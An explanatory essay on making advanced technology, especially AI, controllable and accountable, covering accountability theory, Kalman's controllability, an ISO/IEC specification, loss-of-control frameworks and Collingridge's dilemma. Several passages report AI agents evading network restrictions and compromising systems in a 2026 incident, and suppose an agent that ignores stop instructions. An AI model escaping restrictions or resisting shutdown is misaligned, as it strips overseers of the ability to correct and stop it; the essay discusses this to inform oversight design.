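# Keeping Advanced Technology Controllable and Accountable to People

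## What do "controllable" and "accountable" mean when said of a technology?

Governments, standards bodies and companies have set controllability and accountability as goals for advanced technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). A system is controllable if someone outside it can observe its state and change what it does, which is close to the definition in international standards for AI. Accountability is a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a person or body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Both words are also used more loosely, and people who argue about AI often mean different things by them.

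Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank the patients waiting in its emergency department. The company that built the system is its developer, and the hospital is its deployer. One night the system places a man with an unusual heart condition near the bottom of the list, and he waits four hours. Several people may be able to change what the system does. A nurse may be able to move the man up, the hospital's technicians to switch the ranking off, and the developer to retrain the model. It may be unclear who must explain what the system did, because the man could ask the nurse, the hospital or the developer, and each of them could refer him to another.

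### What people want to control

Control may apply to the ranking software itself. *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, by the organisational researchers Grote, Parker and Crowston, describes people as having control over an AI system when they understand what is happening (transparency) and can influence it in ways they can foresee (predictability). A nurse who can move names up and down the list but cannot tell why the system put them there has influence, but little transparency or predictability.

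The hospital's managers are also concerned with how staff use the software. They decide which wards get it, when a nurse may depart from the ranking and whether to renew the contract. Grote and colleagues distinguish this control over people, in which managers constrain what others do so that it serves the organisation's goals, from control over a system. Control over people can limit control over the system in practice, since software that any nurse could adjust is of little help if the hospital has told its nurses never to adjust it.

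No single hospital or developer decides the direction of medical AI as a whole, including how capable it becomes, how fast, and whether hospitals in general come to rely on it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the heads of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that the technology was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A company that pauses while its rivals continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Each laboratory might therefore control its own systems and staff while the field as a whole moves faster than any of them thinks wise.

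### Having a switch and being able to use it

Rosenbacke and colleagues also distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether people can actually monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to use technical control. Institutional control therefore depends on technical control, but technical control offers little protection if nobody is in a position to use it.

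The hospital could fail any of those four conditions even if the off switch worked perfectly. The night nurse may see the list but not the symptoms used to rank the patients. The rules may let only a senior doctor change the list, and that doctor may be at home asleep. The nurse's manager may be judged on how closely the ward follows the ranking. Or forty people may be waiting, which leaves ten seconds to look at each name. When a decision's consequences can't be undone, control also requires that someone can step in beforehand.

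AI agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little direction at each one. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. According to the United Nations panel findings that Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Even if OpenAI could have stopped the agents in May, its engineers did not yet know how much reason they had to do so.

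### Accountability as a relationship

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to give a count of what they owned, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. The relationship has since reversed, and citizens now expect an account from those who govern them. Bovens (2007), a Dutch professor of public administration, tells this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* and complains that the modern term has become a dustbin for good intentions. He was writing about the European Union and wanted a test of whether an official or agency is subject to accountability at all.

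The test is whether an actor must answer to a forum. The actor is a person or organisation, and the forum is a person or body such as a court, a regulator, a board or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The hospital would meet the test if it had to report the four-hour wait to a health inspectorate that could question its managers, find fault with them and order changes. A press release about the hospital's commitment to patient safety would not meet it, because it is addressed to nobody in particular and gives nobody the power to question the hospital.

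Most public bodies answer to several forums at once. Bovens identifies at least five kinds: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. The hospital might answer to a minister, a court, an inspectorate, the doctors' professional body and a patients' association. These forums ask for different information and judge by different criteria, so an auditor interested in cost could approve a decision about the ranking system that a disciplinary tribunal would condemn.

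Accountability can be split into answerability, which is the duty to explain and justify conduct, and the consequences that may follow from the forum's judgement. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022), in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, find answerability at the core of every account of the term they reviewed. Scholars differ more about consequences. Bovens treats them as essential because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely passing on information. The possibility is enough, and the consequence need not be a formal penalty. In many countries, for example, an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective in securing redress.

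The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron resists linking accountability to punishment. In *Accountability* (2014), he argues that an estate agent owes a client a full account of the work even when the client has complete and justified confidence in the agent and no thought of dismissal. Waldron and Bovens disagree less than it seems, because Waldron's client keeps the power to dismiss the agent and Bovens does not require anyone to use such a power. For AI, the practical question is what happens when no one has that power. A laboratory could record who approved each release of a model and who objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this would create answerability, but that accountability also requires that the explanation can have consequences, such as a correction, a remedy or a sanction.

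### Three senses of one word

People use "accountable" in at least three senses, which *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) distinguishes. Two of them come from Waldron.

Forensic accountability concerns blame. After something has gone wrong, a court or another impartial body assesses a person's actions against a standard that already exists. If the man with the heart condition sues, the hospital faces forensic accountability. Waldron holds that this is not really accountability to anyone, since the defendant ultimately answers to the law.

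Agent accountability means reporting to whoever delegated the task, who decides how to judge the result. The one who did the work must explain what happened. An estate agent, for example, may not tell a client to go and find out, and must, as far as possible, give the account in a form the client can understand. By that standard, a developer that answered a hospital's questions with only a file of computer logs would not yet have given an account.

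As a virtue, accountability is a character trait that people and organisations can have to varying degrees. Those who have it are ready to answer for their conduct, welcome scrutiny and put their failures right. Calls for AI companies to be "more accountable" usually have this meaning. Calling a company accountable in this sense is praise. As Lechterman observes, this is nearly the opposite of the forensic sense, in which calling a company accountable for a death is an accusation. Bovens's definition fits both forensic and agent accountability, because the forum can be a parliament that delegated power to a minister or a court that delegated nothing. Bovens deliberately leaves out the virtue because people disagree about what accountable behaviour consists of.

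The debate over the World Bank shows how these senses can be confused. Political scientists have found the Bank remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. On Lechterman's reading, its defenders mean agent accountability, which concerns how well it reports to those governments, while its critics mean forensic accountability, which concerns how it treats everyone else. Both sides can be right about the facts, but they can't resolve the argument because neither specifies which sense it means. The same could happen at the hospital. A developer that sends a thorough monthly performance report is accountable to the hospital's managers, but a patients' group that has no way to challenge a ranking can still call the system unaccountable.

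Williams and colleagues recommend spelling out the relationship by asking who is accountable, to whom, for what, by which standards, for what purpose and by what mechanism. Others can check the answers to those questions about the ranking system, unlike the claim that "our AI is accountable."

### Responsibility, liability and transparency

"Liability" and "responsibility" are often used to mean accountability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes the three in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, a commentary on its own principles for AI. It defines liability as the adverse legal implications of what a person or organisation did or failed to do. Responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome, and may also carry moral expectations. Accountability is the expectation that those who develop,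 deploy or operate AI systems will ensure that the systems work properly, and will show this through their actions and records. According to Bovens, French, German, Dutch and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent of "accountability" as distinct from "responsibility".

Philosophers disagree about how accountability relates to responsibility. Lechterman reports a prominent view that nobody can be accountable for something without being responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum, an early writer on accountability and computers, held instead that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or technological artefacts do, even if they are not responsible for it themselves. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that an AI system can itself be accountable, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. This does not fit Bovens's definition, in which the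 accountable actor is always a person or organisation with a duty to justify its conduct. Nissenbaum's position is more useful for AI because it keeps someone accountable even where there may be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person seems fairly to blame.

Accountability often requires transparency, but transparency does not oblige any particular forum to examine what is disclosed. It may not even produce understanding. Lechterman recounts that when Reddit released code showing how its content moderation algorithm worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. According to Williams and colleagues, information must first be available, then people must be able to understand it, and then someone must explain it to a particular audience before a forum can hold anyone to account.

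### Why one goal does not bring the other

A hospital could have full technical and institutional control over its ranking system without anyone being accountable for it. Its doctors could inspect, correct and stop the system at will, yet owe no explanation to a patient who asked why he had waited four hours. The hospital could also do the reverse, requiring a doctor to sign every ranking and answer for the results while giving that doctor no way to see how the system works or change the order. Grote and colleagues describe both mismatches, and note that one can lead to the other when a party that has control passes the accountability to a party that lacks control. They want the two together because control enables people to prevent harm and accountability gives them a motive to do so.

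Some political scientists blur the difference between control and accountability by defining an official as accountable when a superior can control them. Bovens rejects this definition because orders, budgets and laws also control what organisations do, but do not in themselves require anyone to explain anything. Accountability is one way of controlling people and organisations, but it does not give anyone control over a machine.

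Accountability is also limited, Lechterman argues, because it mainly checks compliance with standards people have already settled and cannot supply those standards. An inspectorate can establish whether the hospital's system follows the chosen rule for ranking patients, but not whether the hospital should rank them by urgency, by how much treatment would help them, or by how long they have waited. Officials who carry out the orders of a genocidal regime are, in many respects, highly accountable. Under agent accountability, the person who delegates a task can decide how to judge it as the work goes along, but this leaves the choice of standard to that person, and patients may have no say in it. Lechterman does not conclude that accountability must wait for moral agreement. People already agree that some harms are wrong, and records and explanations can reveal problems for which nobody had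 thought to set a standard.

### Who has adopted the two goals

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its latest revision, in May 2024, added that mechanisms should exist, as appropriate, so that people can safely override, repair or decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. A separate principle makes "AI actors", which include the organisations that deploy or operate AI, accountable for the proper functioning of their systems according to their roles. They should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable for this purpose. The principle is incomplete by Bovens's definition because it identifies no forum and attaches no consequences. The Recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

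China has included both goals in its rules for the ethics review of AI research and development. Ten government departments issued the rules on a trial basis in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The rules require organisations to ensure "controllable and trustworthy" AI, according to the unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). Reviewers check whether users can control, guide and intervene in a system's basic operation, and whether plans exist for monitoring and emergencies. For accountability and traceability, they check for logs that cover every stage and for properly qualified staff. Like the OECD's principle, this is closer to record-keeping than to full accountability. The review procedure does provide a forum, because the ethics committee can refuse a project and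 can suspend or terminate one it has approved. The committee normally sits inside the organisation under review, but outside experts appointed by the authorities also review projects on an official list.

"Controllable" has another meaning in Chinese policy. According to the timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for an "independent and controllable" system of AI hardware and software in response to American and allied export controls. The aim is national self-reliance, so that foreign governments cannot cut off the supply of this technology. A country could achieve this and still have AI systems that no user can correct.

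In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct that forbids its models to resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. All four rules apply to the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the rule on correction and shutdown the right one for a machine, but add that it leaves open who holds the switch and who decides to use it.

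## What properties make an AI system controllable?

Control engineers, who study equipment such as cars, aeroplanes and chemical reactors, had an exact definition of "controllable" decades before standards bodies applied the word to AI. They call a system controllable if its inputs can drive it from any state to any other state in a finite time. Inputs are the means by which people act on the system, such as a car's steering wheel. The state is the smallest set of numbers that, together with future inputs, is enough to predict what the system will do.

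In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined a system as controllable if its inputs could bring it from any state to equilibrium. For the systems he studied, this is equivalent to being able to bring it from any state to any other. He also gave a test for controllability, which shows how a system with working controls can still contain something that none of them can affect.

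### A state beyond the reach of any command

Imagine a chemical plant with two vessels. Each one heats itself, and heats faster the hotter it gets. A valve sends hot or cold water around the first vessel but not the second. Let x₁ and x₂ be the number of degrees by which the vessels exceed their target temperatures, let u be the setting of the valve, and measure time in hours. Suppose the temperatures change as follows:

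dx₁/dt = x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = 2x₂

Engineers combine the two equations as dx/dt = Ax + Bu. The matrix A describes how the state x changes by itself, and B describes how the command u affects it. Here A = diag(1, 2), a matrix with 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and B = (1, 0).

Kalman's test for a system with n state variables uses a matrix whose columns are B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. B is the direction in which a command immediately pushes the state, and the later columns are the directions in which that push spreads as the system runs. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix has rank n, meaning its columns point in n independent directions.

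The plant has two state variables, so B and AB are enough. AB is (1, 0), the same as B, so the rank is 1 instead of 2 and the plant fails the test. Whatever the operator does with the valve, the second vessel's excess temperature grows in proportion to e²ᵗ. If it starts one degree too hot, it will be about 7 degrees too hot after an hour and about 55 after two.

Adding a second valve would solve the problem, and so would running the first valve's water around both vessels. B would then be (1, 1) and AB would be (1, 2), which point in different directions, so the rank is 2. One valve can steer both temperatures because the vessels respond at different rates, so the right sequence of hot and cold water can bring both to target. If the vessels were identical, the shared valve would fail, because no setting could affect the difference between their temperatures. Kalman used a similar pair of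 identical parts as an example of an uncontrollable plant. Controllability therefore depends less on the number of controls than on how their effects spread through the system.

The operator also needs to know the temperatures. A system is observable, in Kalman's terms, if people can work out its state from its outputs. Suppose the original plant has a thermometer in the first vessel only. Nobody can see the second vessel overheating, and testing the plant won't reveal the problem either. Kalman (1963) showed in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that the relation between inputs and outputs identifies only the part of a system that is both controllable and observable. An engineer who moved the valve and read the thermometer would get the same results as from a plant with only one vessel.

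The rank test also assumes no limits on the commands. LaValle's *Classical controllability*, part of a textbook on planning algorithms, gives the example of a system whose only command makes its state rise or stay the same. The state can never fall, even though the system would pass the rank test if the command could also be negative. Limits can also create a point of no return. Suppose the plant's valve can go no further than u = −1. If the first vessel is 0.9 degrees too hot, full cooling will bring it back. At 1.1 degrees, it heats itself faster than the valve can cool it, so the operator can never bring it back.

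The rank test does not apply directly to modern AI models because they are not linear systems, in which effects add up in proportion to their causes. It would also be undesirable for commands to be able to drive a model into every possible state, since many of those states would be harmful. But AI systems can have faults similar to the plant's. An operator may be able to reliably stop an AI agent but not the programs it has started on other machines. Like the engineer with one thermometer, a developer who compares only a model's prompts with its answers may learn nothing about a part of the system that affects neither until later.

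### What the international specification asks for

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, is meant for any organisation that develops or uses AI systems. It sets two conditions for controllability. The system must be able to show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to act. It must also be able to accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

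These conditions resemble observability and controllability, but ISO/IEC does not require that commands be able to put the system into every state. Designers should identify a limited set of target states that the people concerned find acceptable, and test whether the system can reach them. For the hospital's ranking software, the target states might be normal operation, a pause that leaves the last list on the screen, and a shutdown in which nurses rank the patients themselves.

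The controller must be outside the AI system. It can be an authorised person or another external agent, such as a monitoring program that halts the software when it detects a fault. ISO/IEC therefore regards a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI's work and one that makes control possible. Even a model trained to accept correction would need the second system.

Controllers act through control points, which are the parts of a system's interface where someone can apply a control. A control point may be a physical switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. The span of control is the set of control points that a controller can use for a particular purpose. To correct one patient's place in the queue, a nurse might need only the function that moves names. To correct a fault that affects every patient with chest pain, the hospital might also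 need the shutdown switch and the developer's retraining tools, and perhaps no one person can use all three.

In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over, perhaps with a confirmation. The transfer does not by itself change what the system does. When a doctor hands the ranking software to the night nurse, the handover does not correct the list, and the nurse may not know whether the doctor had already paused the software. ISO/IEC asks designers to reduce this kind of uncertainty, which can affect the AI system as well as the person taking over.

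Using a control also takes time, energy and other resources, and affects the surroundings. Shutting down the ranking software might take one minute of a technician's time and then an hour of work from nurses who would otherwise be treating patients. If staff expect this extra work, they may put off the shutdown until they are certain something is wrong.

ISO/IEC distinguishes whether a system is safe from whether it is working. A lending system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts the applicant won't repay has failed at its task but has not necessarily entered an unsafe state. A system can also cause harm while doing exactly what its designers specified, and a controller who watches only for malfunctions would miss that harm.

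Some effects remain after the controller has brought the system back to an acceptable state. The hospital can restore the correct order of its list in seconds, but the man with the heart condition has already lost four hours. ISO/IEC advises organisations to consider these irreversible side effects carefully, especially in fields such as manufacturing, where a system may already have cut or melted the material.

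A system in an "out of control state" is unsafe and cannot receive or carry out instructions that would otherwise be feasible. ISO/IEC lists ordinary causes, including a broken connection, a defect, a shortage of resources and a security problem. Ranking software that kept running after its server lost contact with the hospital's technicians could be out of control in this sense even if its AI model had no fault. It is less clear whether the term covers an AI agent that receives a stop instruction and could obey it, but carries on, because the definition describes a system that cannot carry out instructions.

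Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI models, poses a more basic problem. ISO/IEC wants designers to define states that staff can observe, test and bring about through specified operations. But it also acknowledges that nobody can determine all of a deep learning model's possible outputs in advance, so unidentified states can always exist. Designers can't write or test an instruction for a fault they haven't thought of, so they need some controls that work whatever state the system is in, such as a way to cut its access to other systems.

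The specification describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, so meeting it does not guarantee that oversight. It also does not presuppose who or what is in charge. A system could satisfy both of the specification's conditions when its only controller is a technician at the developer, an automated monitor, or a thief who has used a stolen password to take the authorised user's place. The specification covers technical control and leaves each organisation to arrange institutional control.

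### Starting from the people instead of the machine

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that people who warn about losing control of AI seldom explain what control is. They define being in control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and to attain them reliably. By this definition, nobody is in control of winning a fair lottery, because no method achieves it reliably, or of the sunrise, which happens whether or not anyone acts. They consider engineering definitions insufficient because a teacher can be in control of a classroom, and a party in control of a government, without any physical controls.

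The goal-setter may be a person, a company, a loose community or an AI system whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. Chin and colleagues use "system" for whatever the goal-setter relies on to reach its goals. If a hospital's goal is to treat urgent patients in time, the system includes its nurses, beds and rules as well as its ranking software. Being in control requires four things: setting and resetting goals, a working control loop, enough variety in the available responses, and sufficient alignment between the goals of the system's parts.

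People must be able to change their goals as well as choose them, because circumstances change and some goals turn out to be unattainable. Suppose a hospital uses software to rank patients and later decides to give more weight to how long they have waited. If its contract forbids changing the ranking rule, the hospital has lost some control, even if the software follows the old rule perfectly.

A control loop repeats three steps: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The decision-maker must understand the surroundings well enough to predict an intervention's immediate and later effects. Each step can fail while the others work. In OpenAI's 2026 incident, for example, engineers detected the unauthorised traffic but did not understand it well enough to decide what to do.

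Alignment matters because most systems contain people or programs with goals of their own. A delivery company sets routes, rules and bonuses, instead of steering the trucks itself, so that drivers who pursue their own goals also deliver the parcels. Goals need to fit together only where they affect each other, so it doesn't matter to the company whether a driver wants to learn the guitar, as long as he practices outside working hours.

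Chin and colleagues conclude that nobody has absolute control, because goals can prove unattainable, loops can fail, and any system with other people in it leaves some decisions to them. Some social theorists deny that anyone controls a social system at all. Watson and Brezovec, for example, argue that outsiders can only disturb such a system and should try to work with its own logic. Chin and colleagues reply that observing a system and shaping its conditions is much of what they mean by control. This is a fair point, because if imperfect influence didn't count as control, we couldn't describe the difference between a government that can usually carry out its policies and one that can't.

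### Having enough responses

The remaining requirement, variety, comes from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His law of requisite variety, published in 1956, sets a limit on what a controller can achieve with a given number of responses.

Suppose an AI system faces 12 kinds of disturbance and its operators have three possible responses. The usual assumption behind the law of requisite variety is that, under any one response, each kind of disturbance leads to a different outcome. Each outcome can then occur for at most one disturbance per response, or three in all, so the 12 disturbances must produce at least 12 ÷ 3 = 4 kinds of outcome. If only one outcome is acceptable, the operators need at least 12 responses.

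Four is the best case, and it requires the operators to tell the 12 disturbances apart and choose the right response each time. Even then, the pattern of outcomes may make four impossible. Operators who can't distinguish the disturbances may have no basis for choosing among their three buttons.

The assumption can also fail in a way that helps. If one response can turn two kinds of disturbance into the same outcome, the minimum falls from four to two. An off switch goes much further, turning a wide range of faults into the single outcome "stopped". This is why a general stop is so useful for deep learning systems, whose states nobody can list. But it works only if stopping is safe. A hospital can stop its ranking software if nurses can take over, but stopping a ventilator could kill the patient.

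Chin and colleagues distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, which is what it is capable of doing, from its effective variety, which is what it will actually do. Only effective variety counts towards control. If a hospital forbids nurses to adjust the ranking software, their effective variety is zero. A heating system has a similar problem if it is powerful enough for a blizzard but its settings never let it run at full power.

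Giving part of a system a wider range of possible actions often makes that part harder to align. An AI agent with permission to use email, bank accounts and outside contractors can handle more unexpected problems than one that can only fill in a form, but it also has more ways to act against the wishes of the people who deployed it. Restricting the agent reduces that risk but leaves it less able to handle the unexpected. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off that people must keep adjusting as circumstances change.

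### Having enough time

Variety also has a time dimension. A thermostat that measures the temperature once a year won't keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heating. AI agents can act much faster than people can check them, so time may be the scarcest resource in the control loop.

In an invented example, a company's AI agent makes 10 payments a minute, and a fault makes every payment wrong. Staff take 10 minutes to notice, 5 minutes to decide what to do and 1 minute to stop the agent. In those 16 minutes, the agent makes 160 wrong payments. If payments are final as soon as the agent makes them, the company can't recover any of them.

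Now suppose the bank holds each payment for 30 minutes before settling it, and staff can cancel it during that time. The agent still makes 160 wrong payments, but when it stops, the oldest is 16 minutes old. Staff can still cancel all 160, and they have 14 minutes before the first one settles. The table compares this with some other changes the company could make.

| Change to the original arrangement | Wrong payments made | Already final when the agent stops |
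|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 160 |
| The stop takes effect instantly | 150 | 150 |
| Staff notice after 5 minutes instead of 10 | 110 | 110 |
| The agent makes 2 payments a minute | 32 | 32 |
| Payments settle after 10 minutes | 160 | 60 |
| Payments settle after 30 minutes | 160 | 0 |

A faster off switch is the least useful of these changes, because staff spend most of the 16 minutes noticing the fault and deciding what to do. The 30-minute delay protects the company completely only if staff stop the agent within 30 minutes. If they took 30 minutes just to notice the fault, the agent would stop after 36 minutes and the first 60 payments would already be final. The delay would also hold up every correct payment, which is a drawback of this kind of control.

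### Control over the system, or over what people care about

The settlement delay gives the company more control over its money, but it does not make the agent itself more controllable. The agent shows the same information and accepts the same instructions as before. The two accounts of control differ on whether control over the money or control over the agent is what matters.

ISO/IEC addresses control over the AI system itself and expressly excludes the managerial sense of "control", in which an organisation limits activities that create risk. Consequences still matter, because control is effective only if it works as intended, through the right control points and with acceptable side effects. The company could reasonably say that 160 lost payments are not an acceptable side effect.

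Chin and colleagues treat control over an AI system as one possible means to an end. They do not require it as long as people can still get what they care about, such as a reliable food supply. If the faulty agent ignored the stop instruction altogether, the company would lose control of the agent, but it would still control its money as long as the bank could keep cancelling payments before they settled.

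People can also lose control of what they care about while every AI system involved remains controllable. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence. Each chatbot that produced the evidence might show its state to its operator and stop on command, yet the courts would be less able to decide cases properly. No AI system would have taken control of anything, and testing each chatbot against ISO/IEC's two conditions would not detect the problem.

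The broader account is harder to test, however. An engineer can check whether a system reports its state and obeys an instruction, but whether a goal is "plausible" and its achievement "reliable" depends on the context, and Chin and colleagues leave both judgements largely to whoever sets the goal. The broader account could also make losing control of an AI system look less serious than it is. The company keeps its money only because the agent cannot affect the bank's settlement process. If the agent could also change the settlement rules, the company would lose that protection, and the more of an organisation's work an agent does, the fewer such protections are likely to remain. When an agent can affect that much, people may have to control the agent itself to keep control of anything else.

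The accounts also differ on whether it makes sense to discuss control without saying who has it. ISO/IEC can call the hospital's software controllable without saying who controls it. For Chin and colleagues, control always belongs to someone with goals, and one group may have control where another has lost it. If the hospital's goal is to shorten the average wait, the hospital may be fully in control on the night when the man with the heart condition waits four hours.

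## Why is a technology hard to steer once it is in wide use?

A technology becomes harder to steer as other technologies, investments and habits come to depend on it, a process called entrenchment. A hospital that has used its ranking software for a month can remove it in an afternoon. Ten years later, the hospital may have cut the posts of the nurses who once did the ranking and connected its bed-booking system to the software's list. It can still turn the software off, but doing so has become much more expensive.

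David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology to avoid harm, but they usually know too little about its effects on society to justify doing so. Once they do know, the technology is entrenched and, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) restates the dilemma as a choice between predicting the consequences, which fails because predictions are unreliable, and reacting to them, which fails because the technology has become rigid.

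### The case of the car

Collingridge's own example is the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Today these problems are well known but hard to undo.

Scientists learned about the harms slowly and were sometimes wrong. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reports that in the 1930s Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on lead in the environment, produced findings that led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit did not discover until the 1950s that car exhaust was causing the smog in Los Angeles. By the time governments acted, millions of polluting cars were on the road. Some of the remedies also had side effects that partly offset their benefits. The law professor Edward Parson reports in *Social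 Control of Technological Risks* that people drive more when cars use less fuel, which can cancel up to a third of the saving.

Parson nevertheless counts the control of this kind of pollution as a long-run success, because controls lagged behind the harm but then caught up. The car is therefore good evidence that late control is costly and slow, but not that it is hopeless. Collingridge did not rule out control either, but he was gloomier about it, calling it difficult "and not rarely impossible".

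### Why better forecasts would not be enough

Collingridge thought better forecasting would not make up for how little people know about a technology early on, because they are deciding under ignorance rather than risk. Decision theorists say a decision is made under risk when someone can list the possible outcomes and give each a probability, as an insurer does with house fires, and under ignorance when nobody can complete the list. A city council in 1908 might have estimated how many people cars would run over, but it could not have put a probability on smog, because nobody knew of the chemistry that produces it. Many of the car's effects also depended on choices that people had yet to make, such as where to live once they could drive to work.

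Collingridge based his approach on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that scientists can never prove a theory true but make progress by finding errors. He argued that, likewise, nobody can show in advance that a decision about a new technology is right, so a rational decision-maker looks for options whose mistakes will be easy to find and cheap to repair. He distrusted methods that reduce every uncertainty to a single probability, because they can make people appear to know more than they do.

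Collingridge's advice for deciding under ignorance was to make decisions that are easy to correct, choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. He considered these three pieces of advice equivalent. Genus and Stirling draw a longer list of remedies from his work.

### Collingridge's remedies

People keep alternatives available by not relying on a single technology. A hospital, for example, could have its nurses rank patients by hand one day a week so that they don't lose the skill.

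A technology's performance is **insensitive to error** when a mistaken choice works almost as well as the right one and people can correct it quickly. For example, if a nurse picks out the urgent cases and the software only orders the rest, a bad ranking will usually make a patient with a sprained wrist wait longer rather than endanger a patient with a heart attack.

A decision is **easy to correct** when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage before they fix it. For example, a hospital could try ranking software on one ward, with a monthly contract and a doctor who checks twenty rankings each night. Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. When nobody could estimate that cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money.

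Collingridge used **controllability** to mean how effectively, cheaply and quickly society can change the direction a technology is taking. When hospitals use software to rank patients, a nurse who moves one patient up the list corrects a single error, but a health ministry has this broader kind of control if it can change the ranking rule in every hospital within a week because it insisted on that right when hospitals first bought the software.

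**Managing entrenchment** means limiting how much comes to depend on a technology, and continuing to monitor technologies that are already hard to replace. For example, a hospital could require its bed-booking system to accept a list typed by a nurse as well as one produced by software, so that it could remove the software without replacing the booking system.

Another remedy is to reduce the dogmatism of experts. Collingridge thought that official procedures often miss expert bias because one side has more money for research, a few people dominate a field, or secrecy rules protect important facts from criticism. Kehoe, for example, influenced the lead limit in a field with too few rival voices. Collingridge did not mind scientists acting as advocates, as long as institutions expected them to disagree. A health ministry could pay a second team to look for faults in the developer's safety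 study and publish both reports.

Finally, Collingridge advised against **large, indivisible units**. He studied system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, and found the same warning signs in each: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. For example, a country that expects to need 1,000 extra megawatts of electricity in ten years could build one large power station, which takes the whole ten years, or add two 50-megawatt plants each year. If the forecast falls by half after five years, the small plants already supply the 500 megawatts needed and construction can stop, whereas the large station is half-finished and produces nothing.

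Electricity planners can also hide overestimates of demand from themselves, in what Collingridge called the hedging circle. They build extra capacity in case demand grows, customers use more electricity because supply is plentiful, and the high forecast then appears correct. Because the planners count only a shortage as an error, building more large power stations always looks like the safe choice.

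### The price of flexibility

Most of these remedies cost money, as Collingridge acknowledged. Suppose the hospital needs ranking software for ten years. It can rent a system for $1 million a year or commission its own for $6 million upfront. If the software works well, renting costs $4 million more. If the hospital finds after a year that the software does harm and abandons it, renting saves $5 million.

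Collingridge's advice favours renting, but on average renting is cheaper only if the chance of such a failure is above about 44%. Someone deciding under ignorance doesn't know that chance. Croy's main objection is that Collingridge recommends paying for flexibility while holding that people can't make the predictions they would need to decide how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring cars for air pollution, let alone the cost of the pollution. The mistakes that flexibility guards against might also turn out to be rare or trivial.

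Collingridge held that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing what conditions it will face. Even if he was right, this does not establish how much the flexibility is worth. Some decision rules do not require probabilities. One is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Here that means renting, which the hospital could regret by at most $4 million, compared with $5 million for building. But even this rule requires an estimate of how large the losses could be.

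Croy's solution is more modest than Collingridge's. Some technologies' effects are easier to foresee than others, and people in 1990 could foresee the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could foresee those of petrol cars. Croy recommends developing several alternatives when knowledge is poor, and making sure that some of them are easy to correct. This advice is easier to follow than a demand that every technology be flexible, although it assumes that someone can choose the whole set of alternatives.

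### When control has worked

Parson reviewed about forty years of managing environmental and safety risks and concluded that the dilemma is real but often less severe than it sounds. A new technology may cause harm in familiar ways. For example, a new kind of factory still burns fuel and releases chemicals, and regulators already know how to measure and limit many of these.

In other cases, people control a technology well even though they understand its risks poorly. Nuclear power stations and airliners can fail in ways that nobody fully anticipates, but competent organisations run them, engineers build in several layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules. Laboratory research can be even easier to control, because public funders can withhold money and the researchers know one another. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that recombinant DNA, which is made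 by joining genetic material from different sources, might cause a catastrophe. Researchers paused the work while experts assessed the danger, then resumed it under tighter safety rules.

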